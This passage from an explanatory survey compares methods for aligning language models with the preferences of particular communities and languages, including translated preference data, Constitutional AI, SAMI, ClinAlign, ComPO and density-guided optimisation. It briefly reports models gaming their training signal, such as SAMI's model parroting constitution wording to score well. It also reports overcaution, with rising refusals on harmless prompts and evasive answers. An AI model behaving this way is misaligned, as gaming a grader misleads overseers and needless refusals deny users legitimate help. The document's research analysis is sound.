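| Mistral 7B | 58.5% / 68.2% | 27.3% / 52.0% | 24.6% / 48.6% |

In Swahili and Bengali, DPO on translated pairs left every model worse than before. CRPO did better than DPO in all six cases, but three of the CRPO models still did worse than their SFT versions. Translated preferences seem to help only if the model already handles the language reasonably well.

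No speaker of Swahili or Bengali chose between two replies at any stage of this experiment. GPT-4 supplied the original labels, and GPT-5 both translated the pairs and graded the finished models.

### Learning where to start

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026), by Lin, Son and colleagues, still uses labels from the target language but aims to need very few. The researchers treat each language as a separate task and use an existing technique, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), to search for model parameters that adapt well to any of them with a little training. They apply it to both DPO and the reward model in RLHF.

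Training alternates between two steps. In the inner step, a copy of the model trains briefly on preference pairs from one language, $\tau$:

$$\theta_\tau = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;\tau)$$

The outer step tests each adapted copy on fresh pairs from the same language, then uses the results to move the shared starting point:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{\tau}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_\tau;\tau)$$

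$\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary preference loss, and $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which it rises fastest. The step sizes are set by $\alpha$ and $\eta$, and $B$ is the number of languages in the batch. After many rounds, the developer runs ordinary DPO on the target language's few pairs, starting from the final $\theta$.

A toy example shows how this differs from pooling the languages. Suppose the model has one adjustable number, which should be 0 for language A and 10 for language B. A's loss is four times as steep, so one inner step covers 80% of the distance to the right value in A but only 20% in B. Pooled training settles at 2, because errors in A raise the loss more. The two-step procedure settles at 5, because one inner step removes most of the error in A. From 5, one step on A's data leaves the model 1 away from A's value, and one step on B's data leaves it 4 away from B's.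 From 2, those distances would be 0.4 and 6.4.

Lin and colleagues then adapted models to new languages, using 100 preference pairs per language. The table shows selected win rates against the untrained base model on 1,000 prompts, as judged by a reward model (ties are not reported separately). The "pooled" models were trained on the same languages without the inner step.

| Model and method | Target | 100 labels only | Pooled | Meta-learned |
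|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M, RLHF | Indonesian | 48.7% | 44.2% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 270M, RLHF | Slovak | 76.2% | 75.6% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 270M, DPO | Arabic | 53.7% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, DPO | French | 52.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, DPO | Romanian | 57.3% | 58.2% | 62.8% |

The headline gain of 33.4 percentage points came from a very small model in Indonesian. With the 7.1-billion-parameter model, meta-learning scored 5 to 8 points higher than ordinary DPO and 1 to 5 points higher than pooling across three languages. When the target language had 40,000 labels, pooling did better than meta-learning on the larger model in all three languages.

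The untrained opponent is also easy to beat. In a published example, the small base model answered a Romanian question in English, so a trained model could win such comparisons largely by using the right language. The meta-learned model answered mostly in Romanian, though with malformed phrases.

The researchers simulated scarcity by withholding labels. Their judge was trained on the full preference dataset, which wouldn't exist for a language with only 100 labels. Results did not clearly differ between training languages close to French and those distant from it. This is encouraging, but the main dataset comes from a single collection of English instructions, so preferences may differ less across its languages than across real communities.

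Mathematically, the tasks don't have to be languages. A developer could treat support forums as tasks and adapt to a new forum using 100 preference pairs from its members. Lin and colleagues didn't try this, but it would suit a forum better than borrowing across languages.

### A judge that writes bad Norwegian

Even a good translation tends to carry traces of the source language, known as translationese, and a model trained on translated replies learns those traces too. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) avoid this by training the model on-policy, which means on responses it has just generated, and never on translated replies.

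They started with an 11-billion-parameter model that had already read a large amount of Norwegian, and taught it the format of a conversation with 1,000 English examples. In each step of reinforcement learning, the model then wrote eight Norwegian replies to each of 128 translated prompts. A judge, Mistral Nemo, graded every reply with an English reference answer to hand. Training raised the probability of each reply according to

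$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

where $r$ is the reply's grade and the mean and standard deviation come from the eight replies to the same prompt. If the grades average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, a reply with an 8 gets +1 and becomes more probable, while a reply with a 4 gets −1 and becomes less so.

Mistral Nemo writes poor Norwegian, but it only grades replies written by the model in training. The grades shift probability among replies that the model could already write, and those are fluent because it learned Norwegian from native text. Understanding a reply well enough to grade it is also easier than writing a good one.

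Five native speakers each spent 15 to 20 hours comparing the fluency of 300 pairs of responses. With ties counted as half a win, the on-policy model scored 67.5% against a model fine-tuned on translated replies, and 91.8% against Mistral Nemo itself. About a third of the comparisons with the translation-trained model were ties, so the on-policy model won roughly 51 in 100, tied 33 and lost 16. Translation with one of the best available systems therefore did noticeable but modest damage to fluency. When a small, older system did the translation, the resulting model's score on an automatic fluency measure fell from 85.7% to 68.2%.

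Samuel and colleagues repeated the on-policy training with eight different judges. The judges' own fluency scores ranged from 39% to 84%, but every trained model scored between 92% and 94%. Replacing the 1,000 initial English examples with translations, however, lowered the final score from 94.2% to 91.0%, so even a small amount of translated text had a lasting effect.

All eight judges understood Norwegian well, answering 86–92% of questions correctly in a reading test. The result therefore doesn't carry over to Santali, where a reward model can rank the worse of two replies higher. On-policy training would then make the model better at writing fluent bad answers. The native speakers also judged only fluency, so the comparison doesn't show whose advice they would rather receive.

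### The Polish case for human annotators

A Polish government project reached a less optimistic conclusion about doing without human annotators. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how several institutes built a family of Polish models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For preference training, more than 50 annotators annotated over 40,000 examples. They rated single responses, ranked sets of four, or picked the best response during a conversation. If no response was good enough, they wrote one themselves.

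The team worries about negative transfer, where English habits make the Polish worse. After a greeting that ends in a comma, a Polish email should continue in lower case, while an English one starts with a capital. An email in the style of GPT-4 used the capital and opened with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which no Polish writer would naturally use. Fewer than 100 handwritten examples were enough to teach the models the proper conventions.

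Preference training then brought some of the errors back. The annotators were Polish, but they often chose between replies from models trained mainly on English, so even the better reply could contain English punctuation and phrasing. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that manual annotation, evaluation and quality control are "indispensable" for maintaining proper language standards.

The Polish team's evidence supports a slightly different conclusion. The errors returned despite 40,000 human annotations, because choosing between two unidiomatic replies still rewards an unidiomatic one. It helped to have people write good Polish or correct faulty text. The Norwegian method removes the same source of error by using only the model's own replies. The Polish team tried an on-policy algorithm and found that another method worked better overall, but they didn't compare the two on fluency with native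 readers. The disagreement is therefore unresolved, though both teams would warn developers against training on text from English-centred models.

### What translation leaves unchanged

Pęzik and colleagues' Polish models gained their knowledge of the language and culture mostly from native text, while preference training mainly changed how they behaved. On 600 questions about Polish language and culture, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 22% after training on Polish instructions alone and 56% when it had first been trained on a large body of Polish text. Preference training added only another 3 points, but it reduced the share of harmful prompts that produced an unsafe response from 78% to 1%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0.6% to 3.3%.

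Native text and preference labels can't substitute for each other. Translating a preference pair changes the words but keeps the original annotator's verdict. All of RELIC's test pairs carry labels from the English datasets, so a reward model with 100% accuracy in Bodo would agree perfectly with the people who labelled the English versions, but it might not agree with Bodo speakers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that biases in English data may spread to other languages and that their translated benchmarks may miss cultural context.

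Borrowed preference labels suit some subjects better than others. Few communities would want a model to help with car theft, so borrowed labels are probably adequate for that subject. A reply that urges a forum member to contact her treatment team, on the other hand, helps only if she has one. Advice to put her own needs before her family's may seem warm to one group of readers and callous to another. A developer with only 100 native labels would do better to use them on response pairs about subjects like treatment and family than on pairs about car theft.

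A shared language doesn't solve the problem either. The eating disorder forum has plenty of English labels to borrow, but they come from outsiders.

A model trained without translated text can still pick up borrowed values from the model that judges its replies. Pęzik and colleagues warn that training on the output of aligned models can pass on their preferences. The Norwegian model never imitated its judge's sentences, but it did learn which of its replies the judge preferred, and the judge was guided by English reference answers. The Norwegian model's fluency could make this harder to notice, because readers can at least take awkward phrasing as a sign that the advice may have been written with someone else in mind.

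## Replacing comparisons with written principles

The judge model in the Norwegian experiment had no written rule for what makes a reply good, only an English answer for guidance. A developer can instead give the judge a rule, such as "choose the more supportive reply", and have it label as many pairs as available computing allows. Forum members then don't have to read the pairs, but somebody has to write the rule, and the judge model interprets it in each case.

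Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic developed this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses, so they wrote a "constitution" of short principles, 16 for each of two training stages.

### Drafting, criticising and revising

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. The developer then instructs the model to point out what is harmful in its answer and to rewrite it. In one example, the model recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, writes in its critique that this invades the neighbour's privacy, and advises against it in the revised answer. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model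 on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

So far, the principles have produced example texts for SFT but no preference labels. The critiques may matter less than they seem to, since many were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without criticising them first.

### Turning a rule into a label

In the second stage, a model produces the preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and a separate judging model receives the conversation, one principle and the two responses as options A and B. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The developer takes the probabilities that the judging model assigns to A and B and rescales them to sum to one.

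If the judge gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.1, the label becomes 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The reward model then trains on

$$-0.8\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.2\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of A minus the score of B. This loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference for A. Unlike a binary label, this one shows how close the choice was.

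Bai and colleagues also let the judge reason in writing before it chose. The judge then put almost all the probability on one option, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better. This trains the reward model toward a reward gap of at most 0.41, the same target as label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.4$.

Crowdworkers who compared the models in conversation found those trained with written principles more harmless than those trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, though. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The human labels came from an earlier period, when workers had picked the less harmful response, so the older models had probably learned to be evasive.

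Bai and colleagues still relied on people to judge helpfulness, combining 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness with the machine's 182,831 labels for harmlessness. Warmth towards a frightened forum member is arguably closer to helpfulness than to harmlessness.

After too much training, the models began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. When a person asked whether white people are superior, one model assured the person that they were worthy exactly as they were. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve. This required someone to read the outputs and decide what was wrong with them.

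"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes its choice of 16 principles as ad hoc, and recommends that a wider group of people rewrite them and adapt them to where a model will be used. Changing the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. Many of the principles were similar, so the judge may have relied mostly on a general concept of harm.

### SAMI: learning to follow whatever the text says

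*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) removes the judge from training as well. Its method, SAMI, is based on the idea that a pretrained model already weakly connects descriptions of behaviour with the behaviour itself, and that training can strengthen this connection.

A language model first writes principles and their opposites, which the developer combines into different constitutions. For a post about relapse, one constitution might say "acknowledge her feelings first" and another "go straight to practical steps". The model in training writes one reply under each. SAMI then tries to increase the conditional mutual information between replies and constitutions:

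$$I(Y;C \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y \mid x,c)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $c$ the constitution and $y$ the reply. The fraction measures how much more probable a reply is under its own constitution than on average over all constitutions. If the constitution makes no difference to what the model writes, the mutual information is zero.

The average over all constitutions is impractical to compute, so SAMI maximises an estimate based on a small sample. For one post with $N$ constitutions, and a reply $y_j$ written under each constitution $c_j$, the estimate is

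$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\pi(y_k \mid x,c_j)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\pi(y_j \mid x,c_k)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability. The first term compares the matching reply with the other replies under the same constitution. The second compares the probability of one reply under different constitutions. With two constitutions, suppose that each matching combination is three times as probable as each mismatched one. Every fraction is then 3 divided by the average of 3 and 1, or 1.5, and the estimate is $\log 1.5$, about 0.41. The maximum is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

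The formula treats both constitutions equally, so a model trained this way learns to follow an instruction to be cold as readily as one to be warm. The developer's values affect its responses only when someone puts the preferred constitution in the prompt. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also teach models to follow harmful principles.

In their main test, Fränken and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with only six parameter updates on 768 examples. The trained model won 66% of comparisons with its starting version on requests for help and 77% on potentially harmful requests. Against a version of Mistral with standard instruction training, it won 54% and 57%. Each figure comes from 250 prompts, so the standard error is at least 3 points and the 54% could easily be chance. They corrected the rates for response length but don't say how they counted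 ties.

This is an early result with small models. GPT-4 judged which response better followed the constitution, rather than which one people would like. A model can do well on that test, and on the training objective, by echoing the constitution. One principle asked for "detailed and insightful" responses, and the trained model introduced a pumpkin pie recipe as "detailed and insightful". When asked for pranks with a pen, it began by citing "the constitution".

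SAMI doesn't need a competent judge, which matters because small models often judged pairs at chance level in the probe experiments. But the pretrained model must already associate a principle with the behaviour it describes. It probably does for "be concise", but the training data may contain few examples of a forum's particular way of being frank about bingeing, which would leave SAMI with almost nothing to strengthen. Training longer wouldn't fix this, because the model starts to produce gibberish unless something limits how far it moves from its starting point.

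### From 7,034 examples to 119 principles

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with cases and asked physicians to help extract rules from them, rather than writing the rules first as Anthropic's researchers had.

Three physicians each compared two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions, which GPT-5.1 had found in public preference datasets. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. The physicians matched the original users' choices only 60–64% of the time, so patients and physicians may want noticeably different answers.

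GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each pair, a checklist of 7 to 20 items that a good answer should satisfy. One physician corrected the draft and another checked the corrections. The work took 111 physicians a combined 632 hours and cost $15,173, at $24 an hour. If those hours include the three original judgements, each step took a physician about a minute, which is quick for reading a medical question and two answers.

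To make the rubrics reusable, Lyu and colleagues sorted them by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and 21 types of task. Within each category, an algorithm grouped items with similar embeddings, and GPT-5.1 condensed each group into a sentence. Physicians edited the results into 119 principles. For example, the response to a question that might be urgent should use calm language and give ordered next steps, including when to seek emergency care.

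A new question then needs no physician:

1. GPT-5.1 classifies the question and retrieves the matching principles, about 23 on average.
2. It turns them into a rubric for that question.
3. The model in training writes eight answers.
4. A judge, Qwen3-32B, scores each answer against the rubric, and training favours the answers that score best within the group, as in the Norwegian experiment.

Lyu and colleagues applied this to 16,872 further questions. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model scored after training on different rubrics. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with their own rubrics, and "Hard" is its difficult subset.

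| Training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | LLMEval-Med safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.1's draft rubrics | 21.2% | 46.9% | 85.3% |
| Rubrics revised by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% | 81.7% |
| Rubrics from the principles, same questions | 24.4% | 51.1% | 80.7% |
| Rubrics from the principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 87.2% |

On the same questions, the principles did as well on HealthBench as the rubrics that physicians had corrected one by one, but slightly worse on the study's other measures. The unrevised drafts produced most of the gain on the hard questions. They still relied on human judgement, because GPT-5.1 wrote them knowing which answer the physicians preferred.

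A model with 30 billion parameters scored 33.4% on the hard questions, above OpenAI's o3 (31.6%) but below the medical model Baichuan-M2 (34.7%). Most of the competitors date from 2025, so the ranking is of little use for judging newer systems. Lyu and colleagues relied on benchmarks and didn't have physicians compare the finished models' answers. The test consists of checklists, so a model trained to satisfy checklists should do well on it.

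The 119 principles are based on more than 21,000 individual physician judgements, three for each original pair. The method saves only the work of extending them. A forum with 200 members couldn't start with that many judgements and would have to extract its rules from far fewer cases.

### A year with seven scholars

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) left more of the interpretation to people. Senior scholars set out a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Under this framework, a model should ground its reasoning in those traditions, separate facts from moral judgements, and represent recognised disagreements among scholars without treating every position as equal.

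Seven experts in three teams spent about a year turning this into Arabic and English training data. They looked for questions that existing models answered badly, then wrote a better response, edited an existing one or, in about a fifth of cases, used a model's response unchanged. This produced 2,782 examples for SFT, or about eight a week per expert. The answers they rejected also provided 5,386 preference pairs with little extra work.

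Sencar and colleagues added the data to the normal training of a 4-billion-parameter model. The three team leaders then compared versions of the model on 150 new questions without knowing which was which. The table gives shares of all their judgements. In the last column, 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both failed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
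| Standard data against added examples | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 0.183 |
| Standard data against added examples and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% | 0.151 |
| Added examples against added examples and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% | 0.036 |

The examples helped a great deal, although they made up only about 0.1% of the SFT data. Part of the effect may come from length, since the new responses averaged 340 words against 152 for the standard model, and longer responses won more often. Adding the preference pairs gave 28.0% against 20.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166), so the study doesn't show that the pairs helped.

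The agreement figures are a bigger problem for written principles. The three judges had shaped the framework and led the teams that applied it for a year, but they often disagreed on which response fitted it better. Agreement was low in the last row, as expected when two models are nearly equal, but it was also low in the first row, where all three judges favoured the same model overall. An LLM judge given the same framework would have no single human interpretation to match.

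The failures the experts recorded show how this can happen. Some responses sounded certain where scholars disagree, while others dwelt on disagreement to avoid answering. A rule to acknowledge disagreement discourages the first mistake but may encourage the second. Each question has to be judged separately to decide when a response has crossed from one to the other.

Sencar and colleagues don't claim to represent what Muslims in general believe. They also dropped a few questions the reviewers couldn't agree on, so the data provide less guidance on some of the cases where guidance is most needed.

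### Cultural norms written by a model

A year of expert work for one tradition is hard to repeat for every culture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, train a model to write the norms instead. When a user asks about sunscreen for a trip, for example, this model might supply a norm about modest dress. A second model, which needs no further training, receives the question and the norm and adds clothing advice to its answer.

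The training data began with 610 statements of cultural norms from existing collections, covering 124 countries and regions, or about five for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote short scenarios based on these norms, in which a person was about to act, had followed the norm, or had broken it. The norm-writing model, with 9 billion parameters, learned to recover the norm from the scenario.

Adding the generated norms raised the share of responses that reflected at least one reference norm from 52.4% to 76.8% on 483 questions from the SafeWorld benchmark. An LLM judge scored the responses, but two people checked 50 of the questions and found a similar improvement, from 51% to 73%. They scored a norm-writer with no specialised training and three examples in its prompt at 75%. The sample was too small to distinguish that from 73%, so the specialised training may add little to a good prompt.

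Those two annotators checked whether the responses matched the benchmark's reference norms, not whether people in each country would say the norms are right, and two annotators couldn't have answered that for 124 countries and regions. Zhang and colleagues say that their scores don't measure community endorsement. The same family of models wrote the scenarios and reviewed them, so a misconception about a culture could pass through both steps. Zhang and colleagues also warn that generated norms can present a common practice as an obligation, and that any deployment would need evaluation with the communities affected.

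### Two forums that agree to "be supportive"

Suppose two eating disorder forums each adopt the rule "be supportive". Most members of the first are in treatment and remind each other to stick to their plans. Many members of the second have left treatment or couldn't get it, and they take advice to see a professional as a polite way of ending the conversation.

In each forum, a member writes that she fears a relapse. Replies A and B both acknowledge her fear. A urges her to call her treatment team today, while B tells her that others have had weeks like this and asks what happened. The first forum prefers A and the second prefers B, but members of both would say they chose the supportive reply.

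An LLM judge given only the post, the two replies and the rule cannot tell the forums apart. Suppose it chooses A, which 80% of the first forum and 30% of the second would prefer. DPO then receives the same preference pair for both forums and trains identical models. Labelling 50,000 more pairs this way would repeat the mistake wherever the difference between the forums matters, and reinforce it in the second forum's model.

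The 335-person psychotherapy survey left a similar gap, because respondents ranked empathy first but GPT-5 decided which replies were empathetic. Borrowing expert principles would fill that gap with the experts' definition. ClinAlign's guidance on mental health support prioritizes screening for self-harm and violence and directing people to crisis services. Clinicians have good reason for this, because a missed emergency could be fatal. But a forum that adopted the guidance would also adopt a clinical definition of "supportive" that its members might not share.

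The second forum could write a more precise rule, such as "don't suggest professional help unless she asks for it or is in danger". Its members would then have to agree on what counts as danger for someone who has stopped eating, and whoever drafts the rule would decide that for everyone else. The members may have been able to agree on "be supportive" only because it left that question open.

The forum can check how a judge applies the forum's rule by having members label a small sample of pairs. If the judge agreed with them on 35 of 50 pairs, its true agreement rate would probably lie between about 57% and 83%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious misapplication of the rule, and it takes a tenth as many labels as the largest probes used. Members would still have to read those pairs and label a new sample after any substantial change to the rule or the judge.

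Members may not be able to write down everything they know. A member can see at once that reply B suits her forum without being able to write a rule that would distinguish it from other replies that are also kind. A comparison would have recorded her choice even if she couldn't explain it.

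## Inferring preferences from what a community accepts

Forum members already upvote some replies, answer others and ignore the rest, and moderators delete a few. A developer can treat these reactions as implicit preference signals and build a training set from them without asking any member to compare replies about relapse.

### Turning votes into preference pairs

Reddit makes it fairly easy to infer a community's preferences, because users vote comments up or down in topic forums called subreddits. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality.

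Earlier comments stay visible for longer and collect more votes, so vote counts alone would mislead. Kumar and colleagues therefore recorded a preference only when the later of two comments on the same post had at least twice as many upvotes. For example, if a comment posted at nine o'clock has 40 upvotes and one posted at eleven has 90, the later comment becomes the chosen response. If the counts are reversed, they exclude the pair because the earlier comment's lead may come from its extra two hours.

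Their method, ComPO, changes training only by putting the subreddit's name in front of each prompt during both SFT and DPO. One model could then serve both of the eating disorder forums that agreed to "be supportive". The first forum's preference for the reply about the treatment team would no longer contradict the second's preference for the other reply, because each pair would include its forum's name.

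GPT-4 judged the results by choosing which of two replies would get more upvotes in a given subreddit, with no ties allowed. "Plain DPO" in the table means the same training without the names.

| Subject | ComPO's win rate against plain DPO | Win rate with a random subreddit's name against the right one |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
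| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Giving the model the wrong subreddit name made its replies worse in every subject, so it had learned something specific to each subreddit. For example, when someone on r/Conservative asked for reliable news sources, the plain model recommended CNN and *The New York Times*, while ComPO suggested *National Review* and Fox News.

The size of the benefit is less certain. When GPT-4 compared both models with the same SFT models, their win rates differed by less than two points in every subject. Adding the subreddit's name to a reward model's input raised its accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Kumar and colleagues found that the name helped less when a classifier could already guess the subreddit from the post, which may partly explain the small gains.

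ComPO's human evaluation used hired judges who resembled each subreddit's members, such as women for r/AskWomen, because too few actual members could be recruited, even for large public subreddits. Of these judges, 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally. Across eight subreddits, the judges chose ComPO's reply 46.5% of the time and plain DPO's 37.1%, and the rest were ties.

ComPO depends on vote counts for at least two replies to the same post. A small forum may have no voting buttons, and many of its posts may receive only one reply.

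### From accepted replies to training pairs

Gerard and Volkova's density-guided response optimization (DGRO) needs only replies that a community has accepted and the posts they answered, not pairs of competing replies. Upvotes, shares, further replies and surviving moderation can all count as acceptance.

1. A sentence encoder turns every post and every accepted reply into an embedding.
2. For a new post, the developer finds the 150 earlier posts with the closest embeddings and takes the accepted replies to them.
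3. The developer measures how closely those replies surround each candidate reply to the new post. This is the acceptance density.
4. The candidate with the higher density becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected one.
5. The model trains on these pseudo-labelled pairs with ordinary DPO.

The third step uses kernel density estimation, a standard statistical technique. Up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, the score is

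$$\log p(z \mid x, c) = \log\left[\frac{1}{|N(x)|}\sum_{j \in N(x)} K_\sigma(z, z_j)\right], \qquad K_\sigma(z,z_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the new post, $c$ the community and $z$ the embedding of a candidate reply. $N(x)$ is the set of nearest earlier posts, and $z_j$ is the embedding of an accepted reply to one of them. The kernel $K_\sigma$ is 1 when the two embeddings are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Gerard and Volkova choose $\sigma$ with the median heuristic, which in its usual form sets it to the median distance between pairs of points.

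Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, so the kernel at distance $d$ is $\exp(-d^2/2)$, and there are only three accepted replies to similar posts. Candidate A is the warm reply to the member who fears a relapse, and candidate B is the list of health advice.

| Candidate | Distances to the three accepted replies | Kernel values | Mean density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.61 | 0.74 |
| B | 1.5, 2.0, 1.8 | 0.32, 0.14, 0.20 | 0.22 |

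A's density is about 3.4 times B's, a log margin of 1.21. DPO then trains on A as the chosen reply. The training pair records only which reply has the higher density, so a margin of 0.01 would have produced the same pair.

Estimating the density only from similar posts lets the same reply score differently in different situations. A brisk list of steps may suit a member who asks how to find a clinic but not one who fears a relapse. A single density for the whole forum would not distinguish between these situations.

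DGRO assumes what Gerard and Volkova call the acceptance–preference correspondence. They describe this in prose as the claim that replies a community repeatedly accepts are more likely to match its preferences. Their formal statement is stronger, since it identifies the reply with the highest density as the one the community prefers most. The weaker claim is easier to believe, because a forum can accept thousands of ordinary replies and still prefer a rare one.

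### When both candidates are far away

Two irrelevant replies, one at a distance of 5.0 from all three accepted replies and the other at 5.2, have densities of about 0.0000037 and 0.0000013. Neither belongs on the forum, but the log margin between them is 1.02, nearly as large as the margin between A and B.

This is because the kernel's logarithm is $-d^2/2$, which makes the margin $(5.2^2 - 5.0^2)/2 = 1.02$. For two candidates at distances of 0.5 and 0.7, the same gap of 0.2 would produce a margin of only 0.12. The same difference in distance therefore produces a larger margin as candidates get further from anything the community has accepted. A developer who dropped pairs with small margins to clean the data might keep the most meaningless ones.

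Five bandwidths is an exaggerated distance. With the median heuristic, half of all pairs of accepted replies lie more than one bandwidth apart, but few texts on related subjects would lie five apart. The effect is smaller at realistic distances but doesn't disappear. At distances of 2.0 and 2.2 bandwidths, the margin is 0.42, three and a half times the margin at 0.5 and 0.7.

Gerard and Volkova describe a real failure of this kind from an eating disorder community. The discussion was about semaglutide, a diabetes drug that people also take to lose weight. A member had argued that compounding pharmacies, which prepare medicines themselves, were selling it because of a shortage, and that their version wasn't necessarily unsafe. In the community's actual reply, someone who had taken the Hippocratic Oath warned that nobody could guarantee the product's safety because the source of the ingredients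 was unknown.

Neither machine-written candidate came close to that. One claimed to be a pharmacist and asked whether there was a shortage. The other explained that keto is a low-carbohydrate diet that burns fat. DGRO ranked the keto sentence higher, so this pair would train a model to answer a drug safety question with diet information on a forum for people with eating disorders.

Gerard and Volkova attribute the ranking to noise, since both candidates lay outside the region of accepted replies. If so, requiring a minimum density would help. In the worked example, A's density is about 200,000 times that of the better irrelevant reply, so even a very low threshold would separate them. But members who discuss weight-loss drugs may also discuss diets, so the sentence about keto may really have been closer to their replies and might then pass the threshold.

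A stronger language model would probably write fewer irrelevant candidates, but DGRO, like a probe, still couldn't add what both candidates lack.

### The test on seven subreddits

Gerard and Volkova checked the density signal against votes in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. SHP treats the later comment as preferred if it has the higher score. Nobody asked the voters to compare the two comments, so the test measures whether one implicit signal can predict another.

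They embedded both replies from every training pair in each subreddit and hid which one had won. For each test pair, they then checked whether the reply with the higher density also had more votes.

The table compares DGRO's local density with three alternatives. The "neighbour vote" looks up the 150 most similar posts and predicts whichever label is most common among them. Global density ignores the post and uses 1,000 random replies from the subreddit. The supervised model is a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the votes. The last column shows how many training pairs local density needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy.

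| Subreddit | Neighbour vote | Global density | Local density | Supervised model | Pairs for 95% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 58% | 60% | 72% | 74% | 1,450 |
| r/askhr | 55% | 68% | 71% | 75% | 50 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 52% | 49% | 65% | 72% | 850 |
| r/asksocialscience | 50% | 59% | 64% | 80% | 250 |
| r/changemyview | 49% | 57% | 61% | 68% | 250 |
| r/askbaking | 49% | 53% | 60% | 65% | 150 |
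| r/askculinary | 50% | 51% | 57% | 72% | 250 |

Local density, which uses no votes, averages 64%, and the supervised model, which does use them, averages 72%. Density's improvement over chance is nearly two thirds of the supervised model's. Two other encoders changed the results by at most two points in any subreddit, so the finding doesn't depend on one embedding.

The gap to the supervised model ranges from 2 points in r/askhistorians to 16 in r/asksocialscience, but both subreddits have fewer than 200 test pairs. Gerard and Volkova report an accuracy of 64% plus or minus 1 point for r/asksocialscience, but 64% on 188 independent pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The results for the larger subreddits are more dependable, and they include the weakest results.

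The neighbour vote is a weak baseline. A label in SHP records only whether comment A or comment B won, and the Stanford researchers assigned the letters at random, so the letter that won most of the neighbouring pairs doesn't help predict the winner of a new pair. Accuracy should therefore be close to chance, and it was. Gerard and Volkova take this failure as evidence that finding similar posts isn't enough, but the baseline doesn't use the text of the neighbouring replies.

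Global density is a fairer comparison. Local density beat it everywhere, by 3 to 16 points, which supports the idea that the right reply depends on the situation. In r/askhr, where people ask about human resources, global density reached 68%, so a general sense of how people reply in that subreddit was nearly enough.

The figures on data efficiency need similar care. Fifty pairs come from at most 50 posts, fewer than the 150 neighbours the method normally uses. With so little data in r/askhr, every available reply would count as a neighbour, so the method would measure global rather than local density.

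Reaching 95% of peak accuracy is also easier than it sounds. The peak in r/askculinary is 57%, so a coin toss already achieves 88% of it, and 95% of it is an accuracy of about 54%. In r/askhistorians, where there was more signal for density to capture, reaching 95% took 1,450 pairs. A forum with a few hundred old threads could use the method but might benefit much less than these subreddits did. Gerard and Volkova say that small communities still need explicit human supervision.

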